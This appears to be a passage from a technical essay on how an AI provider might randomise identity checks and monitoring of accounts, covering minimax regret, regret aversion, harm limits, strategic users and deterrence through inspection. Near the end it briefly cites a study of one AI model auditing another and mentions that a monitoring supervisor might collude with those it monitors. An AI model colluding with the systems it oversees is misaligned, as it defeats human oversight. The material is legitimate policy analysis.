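In the earlier example of harm that moves to another company, the average effect of a check was between −0.2 and +0.2. Under the formula, the provider should check half of the accounts, which cuts the worst-case regret from 0.2 to 0.1. If up to half of the harm could move elsewhere, instead of up to a third, the range would be −0.4 to +0.2. The provider should then check one third of accounts, for a worst-case regret of 0.13.

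Manski, who derived this fraction, calls the policy *diversification*. The planner accepts a guaranteed moderate loss to avoid a possible large one, much as an investor does by buying two assets without knowing which will do better.

The argument depends on the provider not assigning probabilities. If it thinks +0.2 and −0.2 are equally likely, every share from 0 to 100% has a mean regret of 0.1, so the lottery has no advantage. If it thinks one is more likely, an all-or-nothing rule has the lower mean regret. A safety team with even a rough opinion about how much harm moves elsewhere may prefer to act on that opinion. The lottery makes more sense when the team has no basis for an opinion or its members disagree.

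### Trials that answer only part of the question

Most providers have both problems, because their trials are finite and do not measure quite the right thing. Suppose the provider ran its identity-check trial in one country and now needs a policy for another. The trial estimates the effect in the first country with standard error σ, and the provider believes that the two countries' effects differ by at most k. *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) analyses problems of this kind. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2021) extends the solution to a much wider class.

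If k is no more than about 1.25 standard errors (exactly, √(π/2) times σ), the success rule still minimises worst-case mean regret. The provider should act on the sign of the estimate as if the two countries were the same. If k is larger, one optimal rule is to check the share

Φ(estimate / √(2k²/π − σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the identity-check trial, σ is 0.21, so randomising starts when k exceeds 0.27.

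The threshold comes from finding the case in which the success rule does worst. Suppose that the effect is slightly negative in the trial country, at −m, but as high as possible in the other country, at k − m. The success rule then wrongly declines to check anybody with probability Φ(m/σ), so its mean regret is (k − m)Φ(m/σ). When m is zero, this equals k/2. A small increase in m from zero reduces the missed benefit but makes the mistake more likely. These two changes balance when k is √(π/2) times σ, and the second matters more when k is larger. Above this threshold, the success rule is too predictable, because a precise trial will almost always give the sign of the effect in the trial country, even when that sign is wrong for the other one.

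Randomising reduces worst-case regret only slightly in a small trial. If k is 0.4, the success rule's worst-case regret in the identity-check trial is 0.208, compared with 0.200 for the optimal rule. With 40,000 accounts in each group, the success rule's worst-case regret rises to about 0.35, while the optimal rule's stays at 0.200. More data therefore makes this kind of randomising more valuable, the opposite of what happens with the logistic rule.

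The figure of 0.200 also shows that a hundred times as much data does not improve the optimal worst case. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, had already found this pattern in a related problem, where the trial lacks outcomes for part of the population, such as people who did not volunteer or users whose requests the provider refused. If the missing share is small enough, the planner should ignore it and use the success rule. By Stoye's formula, the provider can ignore a missing share of up to about 4% with 400 accounts in each group, but only up to about 0.4% with 40,000.

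If 10% of the population is missing, the worst-case regret stops falling after about 130 observations, but the provider may still have reason to continue its trial. In the worst case, the observable accounts show no effect, and the overall effect depends entirely on the missing ones. When the observable effect is large, more data still reduces mistakes, but worst-case regret does not reflect that improvement.

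Yata's version covers providers that intervene only above a risk-score cutoff. A provider that checks only accounts with scores above 0.9, for example, has no record of what checks do to accounts at 0.85. Yata assumes that average outcomes, with and without the intervention, can change by only a limited amount as the score changes, which limits the possible effects below the cutoff. The resulting rule compares a weighted average of outcomes above the cutoff with one below it.

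The paper applies this to a programme in Burkina Faso that built schools in 132 villages, chosen from 293 by a score. The decision is whether to extend the programme to the top 20% of the villages that missed out. For a plausible range of limits on how fast outcomes can change, the extension would not be cost-effective under the rule. The provider would also have to choose such a limit, and it cannot be determined from the data.

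### Squared regret when the trial is also biased

*Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* solves the same problem of a trial that may be off by up to k, but for a provider that averages squared regret. The optimal rule is then always fractional, however small k is. It is the logistic formula with a smaller number in place of 1.23. That number falls as k rises, which moves the share toward one half.

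For example, suppose the identity-check trial gives an estimate of +0.1. The rule checks 76% of accounts if the trial is unbiased, 67% if it could be off by 0.2, and 61% if it could be off by 0.4. The success rule checks every account in all three cases, and it is still optimal under mean regret when the possible bias is 0.2.

Mean regret and mean square regret also differ in how they rank two ways of hedging equally between checking and not checking. A provider could check a random half of the accounts, or it could toss one coin and then check everybody or nobody. If the effect is either −0.2 or +0.2, mean regret, averaged over coin tosses, is 0.1 for both methods, so it gives no reason to consider splitting the accounts safer. Mean square regret is 0.01 if the provider checks half of the accounts but 0.02 if it tosses one coin for all of them.

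### Too many optimal rules

More than one rule can be optimal under minimax regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues show in the January 2026 version of their paper that when k is well above the threshold, infinitely many rules share the smallest worst-case mean regret. They construct a second optimal rule besides Stoye and Yata's, and any weighted average of the two is also optimal.

Admissibility does not narrow the choice of rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification with normal estimates, every rule is admissible, even one that checks everybody when the estimate is extremely negative. When the effect in the trial country is near zero, the effect in the other country could be positive or negative, and the data would look the same either way. Any change in how often a rule intervenes must help in one case and hurt in the other, so no rule can be better than another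 in every case. In the 2024 version of the paper, they say they aim to set out these difficulties, not to advocate minimax regret.

Their second rule is the one that randomises least, at least among rules that depend on the same estimate in a regular way. It checks nobody if the estimate is below −ρ, everybody if it is above ρ, and a share that rises in a straight line in between. The number ρ is always smaller than k and solves the equation

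ρ = k(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)).

In the identity-check trial with k at 0.4, ρ is 0.37. The three rules then recommend the following shares.

| Estimate | Rule from Stoye and Yata | Least-randomising rule | Squared-regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.1 | 66% | 64% | 61% |
| +0.3 | 90% | 91% | 80% |
| +0.5 | 98% | 100% | 91% |

The difference between the first two rules matters more in large trials. With 40,000 accounts in each group and an estimate of +0.5, the effect in the second country is almost certainly between about +0.1 and +0.9, so checks help there. The least-randomising rule checks every account, while Stoye and Yata's rule leaves about 6% unchecked, although nothing in the data supports leaving them out. Unlike Stoye and Yata's rule, the least-randomising rule also approaches Manski's U/(U + L) as the trial grows, with U and L taken from the estimated range.

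Montiel Olea and colleagues make a similar comparison by calculating each rule's worst regret separately for every possible effect in the trial population. In their main example, which extrapolates a policy from some countries to another, the least-randomising rule has lower worst regret than the other rule for almost all of these effects. It seems the better default of the two for a provider.

A provider might instead prohibit lotteries, but it would also have to require that a higher estimate never leads to fewer checks. Otherwise, a rule could check everybody when the fifth decimal place of the estimate is even and nobody when it is odd, which is formally all-or-nothing but works like a coin toss. Together, the two requirements leave only cutoff rules. When k is well above the threshold, no cutoff rule achieves the smallest worst-case regret.

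## Theorems on users who look alike but differ

A provider that does not know an intervention's average effect can use a lottery to limit its losses. In *Leave No One Undermined*, Kitagawa and colleagues give a reason to use a lottery even when the provider knows every effect exactly. Accounts with the same usable features can respond to a check in opposite ways, so checking all of them or none of them puts all of the regret on one kind of account.

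Their opening example is a German mentoring programme that helped disadvantaged teenagers and set better-off ones back. A planner who may not ask about family background does best on average by mentoring everybody, and the better-off teenagers then bear all of the regret. The identity-check example has the same structure, with effects of +3 on the risky 20% of accounts and −1 on the legitimate 80%. Checking nobody minimises mean regret but leaves all of it on the risky accounts. (These AI figures, and the others below, are invented.)

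A planner who dislikes this outcome can raise each kind's regret to a power α above 1 before averaging:

L(δ) = E[Reg(X, δ)^α].

The average runs over kinds of account, and no longer over possible trials.

### Regret aversion as aversion to inequality

The justification for this loss comes from a measure of income inequality that the economist Anthony Atkinson designed in 1970. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that Atkinson started from the "equally distributed equivalent" income, the amount that would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution if everyone received it. Inequality is then the proportional gap between this income and the mean income.

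Kitagawa and colleagues apply the same idea to regret. The equally distributed equivalent is the level of regret that, if every kind of account had it, would produce the same loss L as the actual distribution. It equals (E[Reg^α])^(1/α). Since regret is a loss, the equivalent is never below the mean, and the inequality index is

I = (E[Reg^α])^(1/α) / E[Reg] − 1.

Rearranging gives

E[Reg^α] = (E[Reg] × (1 + I))^α.

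Raising to the power α preserves order, so minimising L is the same as minimising mean regret times 1 + I, where I is the index. A provider that minimises L therefore accepts a 20% rise in mean regret if 1 + I falls by more than a sixth. When α = 1, I is always zero, so L depends only on mean regret.

| Share checked | Regret, risky | Regret, legitimate | Mean regret | Equivalent, α = 2 | Index, α = 2 |
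|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 69% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

Checking no accounts gives the lowest mean regret, but a provider with α = 2 considers it as bad as a regret of 1.34 on every account. Checking 75% of accounts removes the inequality. The provider stops at 69%, because checking more would raise mean regret faster than it reduces inequality.

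The index measures inequality of regret, which can be low when inequality of welfare is high. A planner who wants people to end up equally well off needs a different criterion.

### Why the best share lies between none and all

Kitagawa and colleagues prove in their first proposition that, for any α above 1, the best rule is fractional unless the effect has the same sign for all kinds of account within almost every profile. When α = 1, the best rule is the all-or-nothing rule that minimizes mean regret.

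As with hedging against a misleading trial, the reason is that a small regret becomes almost negligible once squared. Checking the first 1% of accounts adds only 0.0001 to the squared regret of legitimate accounts and lowers that of risky accounts from 9 to 8.82. The first few checks therefore reduce the loss, however rare the risky accounts are. Sparing a few accounts also reduces it if the provider starts by checking everybody. Since the loss is a convex function of δ, its minimum must lie between checking nobody and checking everybody.

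For α = 2 the minimum has a simple formula. Let a be the average of τ² within the profile, and let b be the part of that average that comes from accounts with a positive effect. The average squared regret in the profile is then

b(1 − δ)² + (a − b)δ².

Its slope is 2aδ − 2b, which is zero when δ = b/a. The best share is therefore

δ*(w) = E[τ² 1{τ ≥ 0} | w] / E[τ² | w].

In the identity-check example, b is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and a is 1.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the provider should check 1.8/2.6, or 69%, of accounts. This lowers welfare by 14 units per 100 accounts compared with checking nobody.

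A provider that rules out lotteries still has to decide whether it is regret-averse. If it must check everybody or nobody, average squared regret is 0.8 for checking everybody and 1.8 for checking nobody. A provider that minimizes average squared regret should therefore check everybody, whereas one that minimizes mean regret should check nobody.

The best share rises quickly with α at first, from 14% at α = 1.1 to 63% at α = 1.5, and then more slowly, to 69% at α = 2 and 72% at α = 3. As α grows, the share approaches 75%, where both kinds of account have the same regret. This limit is Manski's U/(U + L) with U = 3 and L = 1, and it would be the same if only one account in a thousand were risky. A very regret-averse provider ignores how common each kind of account is, just as a minimax-regret provider ignores how likely each state is.

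Better usable features reduce the need for a lottery. With the imperfect sign described earlier, which flags half of the risky accounts and 5% of the legitimate ones, a provider with α = 2 should check 96% of flagged accounts and 54% of unflagged ones. If the sign were perfect, the effects within each profile would be all positive or all negative, and no lottery would be needed.

### When the provider can check only some accounts

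Checks take staff time, so a provider may have to limit them to a share t of all accounts. For α = 2, Kitagawa and colleagues work out how to divide this capacity among profiles. Let p_j be the share of accounts in profile j, and let a_j and b_j be that profile's values of a and b. One more check in profile j reduces squared regret at the rate 2b_j − 2a_jδ_j, which falls as the provider checks more of the profile. The best plan makes this rate equal in every profile where the provider checks anybody. If λ is the common rate, then

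δ_j = b_j/a_j − λ/(2a_j),

or zero where this would be negative. The value of λ that uses exactly the available capacity is

λ = (Σ p_j b_j/a_j − t) / Σ p_j/(2a_j),

where the sums cover only the profiles that receive some checks. If the unconstrained shares already fit within the capacity, λ is zero.

Suppose there is a second, equally common profile in which only 5% of accounts are risky and the effects are the same. Its b is 0.45 and its a is 1.4, so without a limit the provider would check 32% of its accounts. The provider would also check 69% of the first profile, for a total of 51% of all accounts. If the provider can check only 30% of all accounts, λ is 0.75, and the shares fall to about 55% in the first profile and 5% in the second. If it could check less than 26%, it would check no accounts in the second profile.

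A provider that minimises mean regret would leave all of this capacity unused, because the average effect is negative in both profiles. If some average effects were positive, it would check everyone in the profile with the largest average effect, then move to the next largest, until capacity ran out. Only the last profile it reached could have a lottery. Minimising squared regret instead spreads a shortage over every profile that still gets checks.

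### Averages for a group and results for a person

The regret of 0.92 for risky accounts in the table describes none of them. After the lottery, a risky account has either had a check, and has no regret, or has not, and has a regret of 3. If the provider squares regret for each account after the lottery, the average is

0.2 × 9 × (1 − δ) + 0.8 × 1 × δ = 1.8 − δ.

This is a straight line in δ, so the best rule is again all-or-nothing, in this case checking everybody. Powers other than 2 also give a straight line, because δ only determines how many accounts end up in each position. The result therefore depends on the point at which the provider applies the power, even though the effects and α stay the same.

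| When the provider squares regret | Best share to check |
|---|---|
| After averaging over all accounts | 0% |
| After averaging within each kind of account | 69% |
| For each account, after the lottery | 100% |

Kitagawa and colleagues discuss the first possibility but reject it because it produces the same rule as mean regret and so gives no weight to inequality.

Research on fair division makes the same distinction between judging a lottery *ex ante*, before the draw, and *ex post*, after it. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) shows that total expected welfare is the same from both viewpoints, because expectations are linear, but fairness can differ greatly. In one of its examples, a division that leaves nobody envious in expectation has only about a 1% chance of leaving nobody envious after the draw. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) compares the largest expected cost that anyone faces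 with the expected value of the largest cost that anyone ends up with. In the identity-check example, the provider minimizes the largest expected regret by checking 75% of accounts. But in a large population any lottery will almost certainly miss some risky account, which then has a regret of 3, so the provider must check everybody to keep the largest actual regret down.

Society tolerates some lotteries of this kind. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, notes that democracies usually want equal treatment ex post, so that people with identical incomes, deductions and exemptions pay the same tax. Yet Americans also accept random tax audits, airport screening and calls for jury service, which give people equal chances but unequal results. Random identity checks would resemble audits, which makes them easier to defend against the charge of arbitrariness. But the resemblance is no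 reason to prefer them to checking everybody, which gives people both equal chances and equal results.

One reason to prefer a fraction is that the group's average matters in itself. In the mentoring example, a government might care how better-off teenagers do as a group and accept that individual results will vary. That concern is harder to defend for risky accounts. Their regret is mostly harm to strangers, and few people would want to divide losses fairly between attackers and students. A provider could reasonably want to divide them between victims and students, but then it should calculate regret for victims. If the provider assigns regret to the attacker's account, an attack that harms one person by 100 units produces the same regret as one that harms a hundred people by 1 unit each. If it assigns regret to the people who suffer, the two attacks produce very different squared regrets.

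Fractions are easier to justify when the provider repeats the intervention often enough for every user to experience the average effect, which can happen with monitoring but not with a one-time identity check. Suppose that monitoring all of a user's sessions has an effect of +3 or −1, that monitoring some of them has a proportional effect, and that the provider selects each session at random. If the provider squares each user's actual regret, it should monitor 88% of sessions when users have two each and 71% when they have ten, with the share approaching 69% as the number of sessions grows.

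The assumption of proportional effects may fail even for monitoring. If an attacker does all the damage in a single session, the provider either watches that session or misses it, so the result is again a lottery. If the provider closes an account after one suspicious session, monitoring a small share of sessions could stop most persistent offenders.

A further difficulty with averaging within kinds is that the answer depends on how finely the records divide people. The effect of +3 on risky accounts is an average over the 4% who would go on to cause a harm worth 100 units and the 96% who would not. Suppose that better records could identify this 4%, which is 0.8% of all accounts in the profile, but that the provider still could not use the new information when it decides. The effect would be +99 for them and −1 for everyone else, including the other risky accounts. Neither the checks nor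 the users have changed, so the average effect is still −0.2 and checking nobody still minimises mean regret. But the share of accounts to check that minimises squared regret rises from 69% to 99%. If the records did not separate risky from legitimate accounts at all, that share would be zero.

Kitagawa and colleagues note that Atkinson's measure applied to individuals while theirs applies to groups, and suggest treating each value of X as an individual. For AI harms, which are often rare and severe, the choice of groups can matter more than the choice of α. A provider that uses squared regret should therefore choose its account groups for reasons it can defend, rather than use whatever categories its database records.

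### Who chooses the degree of aversion

*Comparing Income Distributions* treats inequality aversion as a property of "the judge", the person who evaluates the distribution. This aversion is a value judgement, so data on the effects of checks cannot determine it. Kitagawa and colleagues use α = 2 for their estimation method because it turns the problem into a form of least squares, which is tractable. Tractability is a good reason for a statistician to choose that value, but it doesn't justify the result to users and potential victims.

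A provider can find its own α by asking what regret, if every account had it, would be as bad as 20% of accounts having a regret of 3 and the rest having none. An answer of 0.6, the mean, implies α = 1. An answer of about 1.0 implies α = 1.5, while 1.3 implies α = 2 and 1.8 implies α = 3. People may find this question easier to discuss than an exponent, and the provider can compare their answers to find disagreements between, for example, a safety team and a support team.

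Manski asks more generally whose values a planner should use. He quotes Paul Samuelson's view that economists may legitimately examine the consequences of value judgements they do not share. In his own work he has chosen "pragmatic" welfare functions, based on guesses about society's values, studies of people's preferences and analytical convenience. But he worries that economists commonly use welfare functions that are far from what people want. A company that chooses α for its customers has the same problem, and it also has an interest in the result, because checks cost it money and drive away users.

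An online platform making this choice would have some precedent. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) applies the Atkinson index to A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, and includes guidance on setting the aversion parameter. It analyses thousands of experiments and reports that changes with no effect on the average of a metric often affect some users, and that effects on inequality are often unintended. The paper uses the index to measure inequality in outcomes, so an aversion parameter chosen for that purpose would not apply to regret.

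In the identity-check example, a provider that chose α after seeing the calculations could justify any share from 0% to 75%. The provider would be more credible if it chose α first or published the best share for several values of α. The exact value of α matters less once it is well above 1. If lotteries are not allowed, it matters only whether α is above or below 1.26, where the best policy changes from checking nobody to checking everybody.

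### Limiting the number of people harmed

Several statisticians start instead from the medical principle of "do no harm". They ask how many people an intervention makes worse off, and either give those people extra weight or limit their number.

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, consider yes-or-no outcomes such as survival. Each person belongs to one of four types. The intervention may be useful, so that the person does well only with it, or harmful, so that the person does well only without it. For the other two types it makes no difference, because they do well either way or badly either way. If a useful intervention is worth u_g, a harmful one costs u_l, and every intervention has a further cost c, then the expected gain from intervening on people with features x is

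u_g τ(x) + (u_g − u_l) h(x) − c,

where h(x) is the share for whom the intervention is harmful. When u_g and u_l are equal, the middle term disappears and only the average effect matters. A planner who considers it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one sets u_l higher, which lowers the gain from any intervention that harms some people.

A trial does not reveal h(x), however large it is, because it shows only one of each account's two possible outcomes. Suppose that 80% of accounts turn out well without a check and 85% with one. The check could help 5% of accounts and harm none, or help 20% and harm 15%, and both would fit the results. If harming an account counts twice as much as helping one and checks have no other downside, the check is worthwhile only if it harms fewer than 5% of accounts, which the trial cannot determine.

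Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore minimise the largest possible loss compared with some other policy. When they apply this to an invasive heart procedure, the resulting rules vary considerably with the weight given to harm and with whether the comparison policy is always using the procedure, never using it, or using it perfectly. Regret aversion across kinds of account avoids this problem because it needs only the average effect for each kind, which a trial can estimate.

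*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) shows that a trial can be used to rank policies by a loss that depends on what would happen under each option only if that loss is a sum of separate terms, each depending on the outcome under one option. With two options, every such sum ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss based on actual outcomes alone. So with two options, giving extra weight to individuals who are harmed either produces a ranking that an ordinary loss could also produce, or depends on something that cannot be learned from the trial.

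With three or more options, a trial can rank policies under more kinds of penalty. Koch and Imai's example is a judge who can release an arrested person, release them under supervision, or detain them. A trial can still rank the policies if the judge adds a penalty for choosing a harsher option when a milder one would have led to no crime. But an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented depends on two outcomes for the same person, and the trial cannot show how often both occur. A provider that chooses between answering, answering with monitoring, and refusing is in a similar position. It can count needless refusals as a separate harm, but it cannot measure how often monitoring would have prevented harm from an answer given without it.

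A planner can also limit harm instead of weighting it. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) maximises the average outcome while keeping the share of people harmed below a fixed limit. It compares a drug that helps 80% of patients and harms 20% with one that helps 60% and leaves the rest unaffected. Both have an average effect of 0.6, but only the first counts towards the limit. If the limit is low enough to affect the choice of rule, the best rule treats a group only if treatment helps more than 1 + β times as many people as it harms, where β rises as the limit becomes stricter. Any such limit is therefore equivalent to some extra weight on harm. A safety team may still find it easier to agree that checks should needlessly burden at most 5% of users than to agree on a weight.

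The share of users harmed is uncertain, so *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) limits the largest share that the data allow. In the example with success rates of 80% without a check and 85% with one, checks could harm at most 15% of accounts. This maximum falls to 12% if the provider can assume that accounts which do well without a check are no less likely than others to do well with one. With two options, the best rule ranks groups by their average benefit divided by their worst-case harm, and intervenes in that order until it reaches the limit. Only the last group might need a lottery, as with a capacity limit under mean regret.

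For example, suppose a check is worth +5 for a risky account and −1 for a legitimate one, and two equally common profiles contain 40% and 20% risky accounts. The average benefit of a check is 1.4 in the first profile and 0.2 in the second. If harm is counted by kind of account, the average harm is 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second, so the first has a much higher ratio of benefit to harm. If the provider allows an average harm of 0.35 per account across both profiles, it can check all of the first profile and 12.5% of the second.

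People disagree about whether individual harm should count at all once a planner knows the average effect. Scauda and colleagues discuss a much-debated example in which a drug reduces deaths by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms none of the women, but among the men it saves 49% and kills 21%. They consider it a very difficult ethical question whether this is any reason to withhold the drug from men. They claim only that women should come first if there is not enough for everyone.

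These limits also depend on the provider's current policy, since harm means making someone worse off than under that policy. Suppose a check has the original effects of +3 on risky accounts and −1 on others, 20% of accounts are risky, and the allowed harm is 0.1 per account. The average effect of a check is negative, so a provider that checks nobody has no reason to start, and one that checks everybody would raise average welfare by stopping. But stopping entirely would cause harm of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per account, so the limit allows the provider to stop checking only a sixth of its accounts.

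## Models of users who respond to the rule

The rules so far treat an account's usable features as fixed. But many features reflect what people do, and people who know how a provider uses a feature can change it. If a rule checks every account that shows a certain sign and no others, a misuser avoids the check entirely by dropping the sign. If it checks only half of those accounts, dropping the sign takes the same effort but brings half the benefit. (The AI figures below are again invented.)

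Munro (2020), in *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, cites the example of the Chinese shopping site Alibaba, which offered a discount to customers who left a product in their cart for 24 hours. Customers responded by leaving more items in their carts. A company could try to keep its rule secret, but Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, consider this impractical because some information always leaks and the public increasingly wants transparency.

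### When users choose their features

Munro models the problem as a game. The planner first announces what share of people it will treat at each value of a feature. Each person then chooses which value to show, weighing the treatment against the burden of changing the feature. Finally, the planner assigns treatment at random according to the announced shares.

This planner aims only to maximize average welfare. If users' features were fixed, it would treat either everyone with a given feature or no one. Here, the share it treats also affects which users show each feature, so average welfare is not linear in that share, and the best rule can treat only some of the users who show the same feature.

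In Munro's main example, half of a shop's customers would pay full price and the other half might buy only with a coupon. The hesitant customers always leave the product in their cart for a while. If the shop sends a coupon to everyone who does this, half of the full-price customers start doing it too. The shop earns most by sending coupons to only 75% of those who wait, although this raises profit only from $5.63 to $5.70 per customer.

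An AI provider has the opposite problem, because its users want to avoid the intervention. Suppose that 20 of every 100 accounts are risky and that a check again has an effect of +3 on a risky account and −1 on a legitimate one. All the risky accounts and 10 of the legitimate ones show some visible sign. Risky users can drop the sign at a cost that varies between them, and if the provider checks a share p of the accounts with the sign, a share 0.75p of risky users drop it. Legitimate users don't bother. The welfare gain per 100 accounts is then

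p × [3 × 20(1 − 0.75p) − 10] = 50p − 45p².

| Share of accounts with the sign that the provider checks | Risky users who drop the sign, out of 20 | Welfare gain per 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 12.8 |
| 56% | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| 80% | 12 | 11.2 |
| 100% | 15 | 5.0 |

Checking 56% of the accounts with the sign produces nearly three times the gain of checking all of them, but an analyst could easily miss this. When the provider checks every account with the sign, 5 risky and 10 legitimate accounts still show it, and the average effect of a check on them is +0.33. The average effect on all other accounts is negative, so the all-or-nothing rule looks correct in the data collected under it.

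Munro's general condition separates two consequences of treating slightly more people with feature x. The direct one is f(x)τ(x), where f(x) is the share of people who show x and τ(x) is the average effect of treatment on them. The indirect one, s(x), is the change in welfare from people switching features. An all-or-nothing rule cannot be optimal if, for some x, s(x) has the opposite sign to τ(x) and is larger in size than f(x)τ(x). In the example, when the provider checks every account that shows the sign, the direct term is 0.15 × 0.33 = 0.05 and s is −0.45.

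Whether s is positive or negative depends on who responds. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, expresses this through the average effect on people on the verge of switching. In one of Munro's examples, a firm offers an upgrade to customers who complete a course. The customers who take the course to get the offer are the ones the upgrade suits, so the firm should make the offer to everyone who completes the course. Similarly, if only legitimate users dropped the sign, the accounts that still showed it would be riskier on average, and the provider should check all of them. A good feature for a provider is therefore one that legitimate users can change easily and misusers can't.

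The lottery also works only if users know the rate. Munro considers people who respond as if treatment were certain. If risky users did this, 15 of the 20 would drop the sign whatever the provider did. Checking 56% of the remaining accounts instead of all of them would then lower the gain from 5 to 2.8.

An ordinary trial does not reveal the best share, because users have no reason to change their features when every account has the same chance of a check. To learn how users respond, the provider has to change the rule.

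### Noise and the cost of changing features

Braverman and Garg study *strategic classification*, which concerns rules for sorting people who can alter their features. Unlike Munro's planner, they count the resources people use to make those changes, at least for qualified people.

In one of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100 and people with 50 or more are qualified. Raising a score by three points takes as much effort as acceptance is worth. A cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because nobody below 50 finds it worthwhile to reach 52. But people at 50 and 51 have to raise their scores by two points and one point respectively, although their original scores already showed they were qualified.

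Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the effort needed to change a score, accuracy minus wasted effort is highest under a rule that gives nobody a reason to change their score. Under this rule, the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the score, so the gain from moving between two scores never exceeds the effort required.

Suppose that half of the applicants for a less restricted model are qualified and have a credential. The other half could fake one at a cost equal to half the value of access. If the provider admits everyone with a credential, all applicants will show one and half of the provider's decisions will be wrong. Braverman and Garg describe a case with the same numbers in which the rule accepts everyone who looks qualified and half of the others. Nobody gains by faking under this rule, and 75% of decisions are correct.

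That solution still gives access to half of the unqualified applicants, which a provider worried about misuse would not want. The provider could achieve the same accuracy by admitting half of the applicants with a credential and none of those without one, in which case all of its mistakes would be refusals of qualified people.

Either lottery requires a promise the provider will be tempted to break. If nobody fakes a credential, the provider could make perfect decisions by admitting everyone who has one, but applicants who expect it to do so will start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that every lottery more accurate than the best all-or-nothing rule has this weakness. The problem is worse with several institutions, because each has little influence on how applicants behave.

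Their alternative is an all-or-nothing rule on a noisier feature. If unqualified applicants look qualified half the time by chance, faking gains them too little to be worthwhile, and accuracy is again 75%. An institution can commit to this more easily, for example by limiting the information it receives.

Noise can also reduce unfairness. Braverman and Garg give an example with two equally qualified groups, one of which can change its features more easily. The most accurate single cutoff suits the larger group better, so the smaller group gets less accurate decisions, whichever group finds change easier. With enough noise, nobody in either group changes features, and decisions are equally accurate for both. Their results cover only a single feature, but providers usually have many.

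### How much monitoring deters misuse

Inspection games ask how often an inspector has to look in order to deter a violation. Suppose a misuser gains g when nobody is monitoring and loses f when somebody is. If the provider monitors a share m of accounts at random, the misuser expects (1 − m)g − mf. This is zero or less when

m ≥ g/(g + f).

With g = 1 and f = 4, monitoring 20% of accounts is enough to deter misuse. Deterring a misuser with g = 100 and the same f would require monitoring 96%, so a rate that deters casual misuse may not deter someone planning a serious attack.

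The formula assumes a credible penalty, a rate that users know, and users who weigh gains against losses rationally. It also assumes that monitoring always detects misuse. If monitoring detects half of the misuse, the required share doubles to 40%. If it detects less than 20%, even monitoring every user is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar model to companies that handle personal data and recommends raising the chance of detection before raising the penalty.

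Deterrence also makes trials misleading. Suppose the provider monitors a random 20% of accounts and users don't know which ones. Misusers in the monitored and unmonitored groups face the same risk and behave the same way, so comparing the groups shows no reduction in misuse, even if the policy has deterred everyone. The welfare formula used so far assumes that monitoring one account does not affect the others, and deterrence violates that assumption.

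The provider may also find it hard to keep monitoring once misuse has stopped, because there are no misusers left to catch. Suppose monitoring an account costs 1 unit and catching a misuser is worth 10. A provider that decides each time whether to monitor will do so only if it expects at least 10% of users to misuse the model, so the equilibrium misuse rate is 10%. Raising the penalty for misuse from 4 to 9 cuts the monitoring rate from 20% to 10% but leaves misuse at 10%.

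*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies one AI model auditing another, finds the same pattern and notes that economists call it the "paradox of penalties". It mentions a remedy from earlier research in which a supervisor with separate rewards does the monitoring, although the supervisor might then collude with those it monitors. A provider could do something similar by requiring its monitoring team to complete a fixed number of random reviews, whether or not the team finds anything.

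A brief from the Cato Institute (2022) reports that random audits work better than predictable ones when audits are costly and people can hide what they do. *Timing of Inspections Predictable* finds that random inspections are best when effort mainly delays breakdowns, and regular inspections are best when effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Preventing misuse seems closer to delaying breakdowns, which would favor random inspections.

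### Concentrating checks on one group

If a provider needs to monitor 20% of accounts to deter misuse but has staff for only 10%, spreading the checks evenly deters nobody. If it instead announces that it will monitor 20% of one half of accounts and none of the other half, it deters half of the misusers.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives a more extreme example. Half of a town's 100 citizens would commit a crime unless they were certain to be caught, and the police can check 50 people. If the police choose people at random, the crime rate is 50%. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of the population and are no more criminal than the rest, the rate falls to 25%.

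Concentrating checks works in these examples because a low rate of checks deters almost nobody and a higher rate deters many. If each additional check deters less than the one before, the police should spread their checks evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police generally need at most two groups with different rates. Concentrating checks also works only if people know which group they are in and cannot switch.

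They test the model on radar controls in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003. Drivers on an announced stretch of road had a 20–24% chance of being monitored, compared with 1–2% at other times. The announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by 2% to 19%, depending on the road and the statistical model. When the police could issue more than twice as many tickets, they announced about five times as many controls but kept the intensity of each roughly the same, as the model predicts. The data do not directly show that spreading the monitoring evenly would have deterred fewer drivers.

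In the eye-colour example, about 25 of the 50 people that the police check at random are innocent, and they have eyes of either colour. Under the crackdown, all 50 are innocent and have brown eyes. The best groups for a crackdown are those that people cannot leave, and these often correspond to characteristics such as nationality or age. A deterrence argument could therefore lead a provider to single out a protected group that is no more dangerous than any other.

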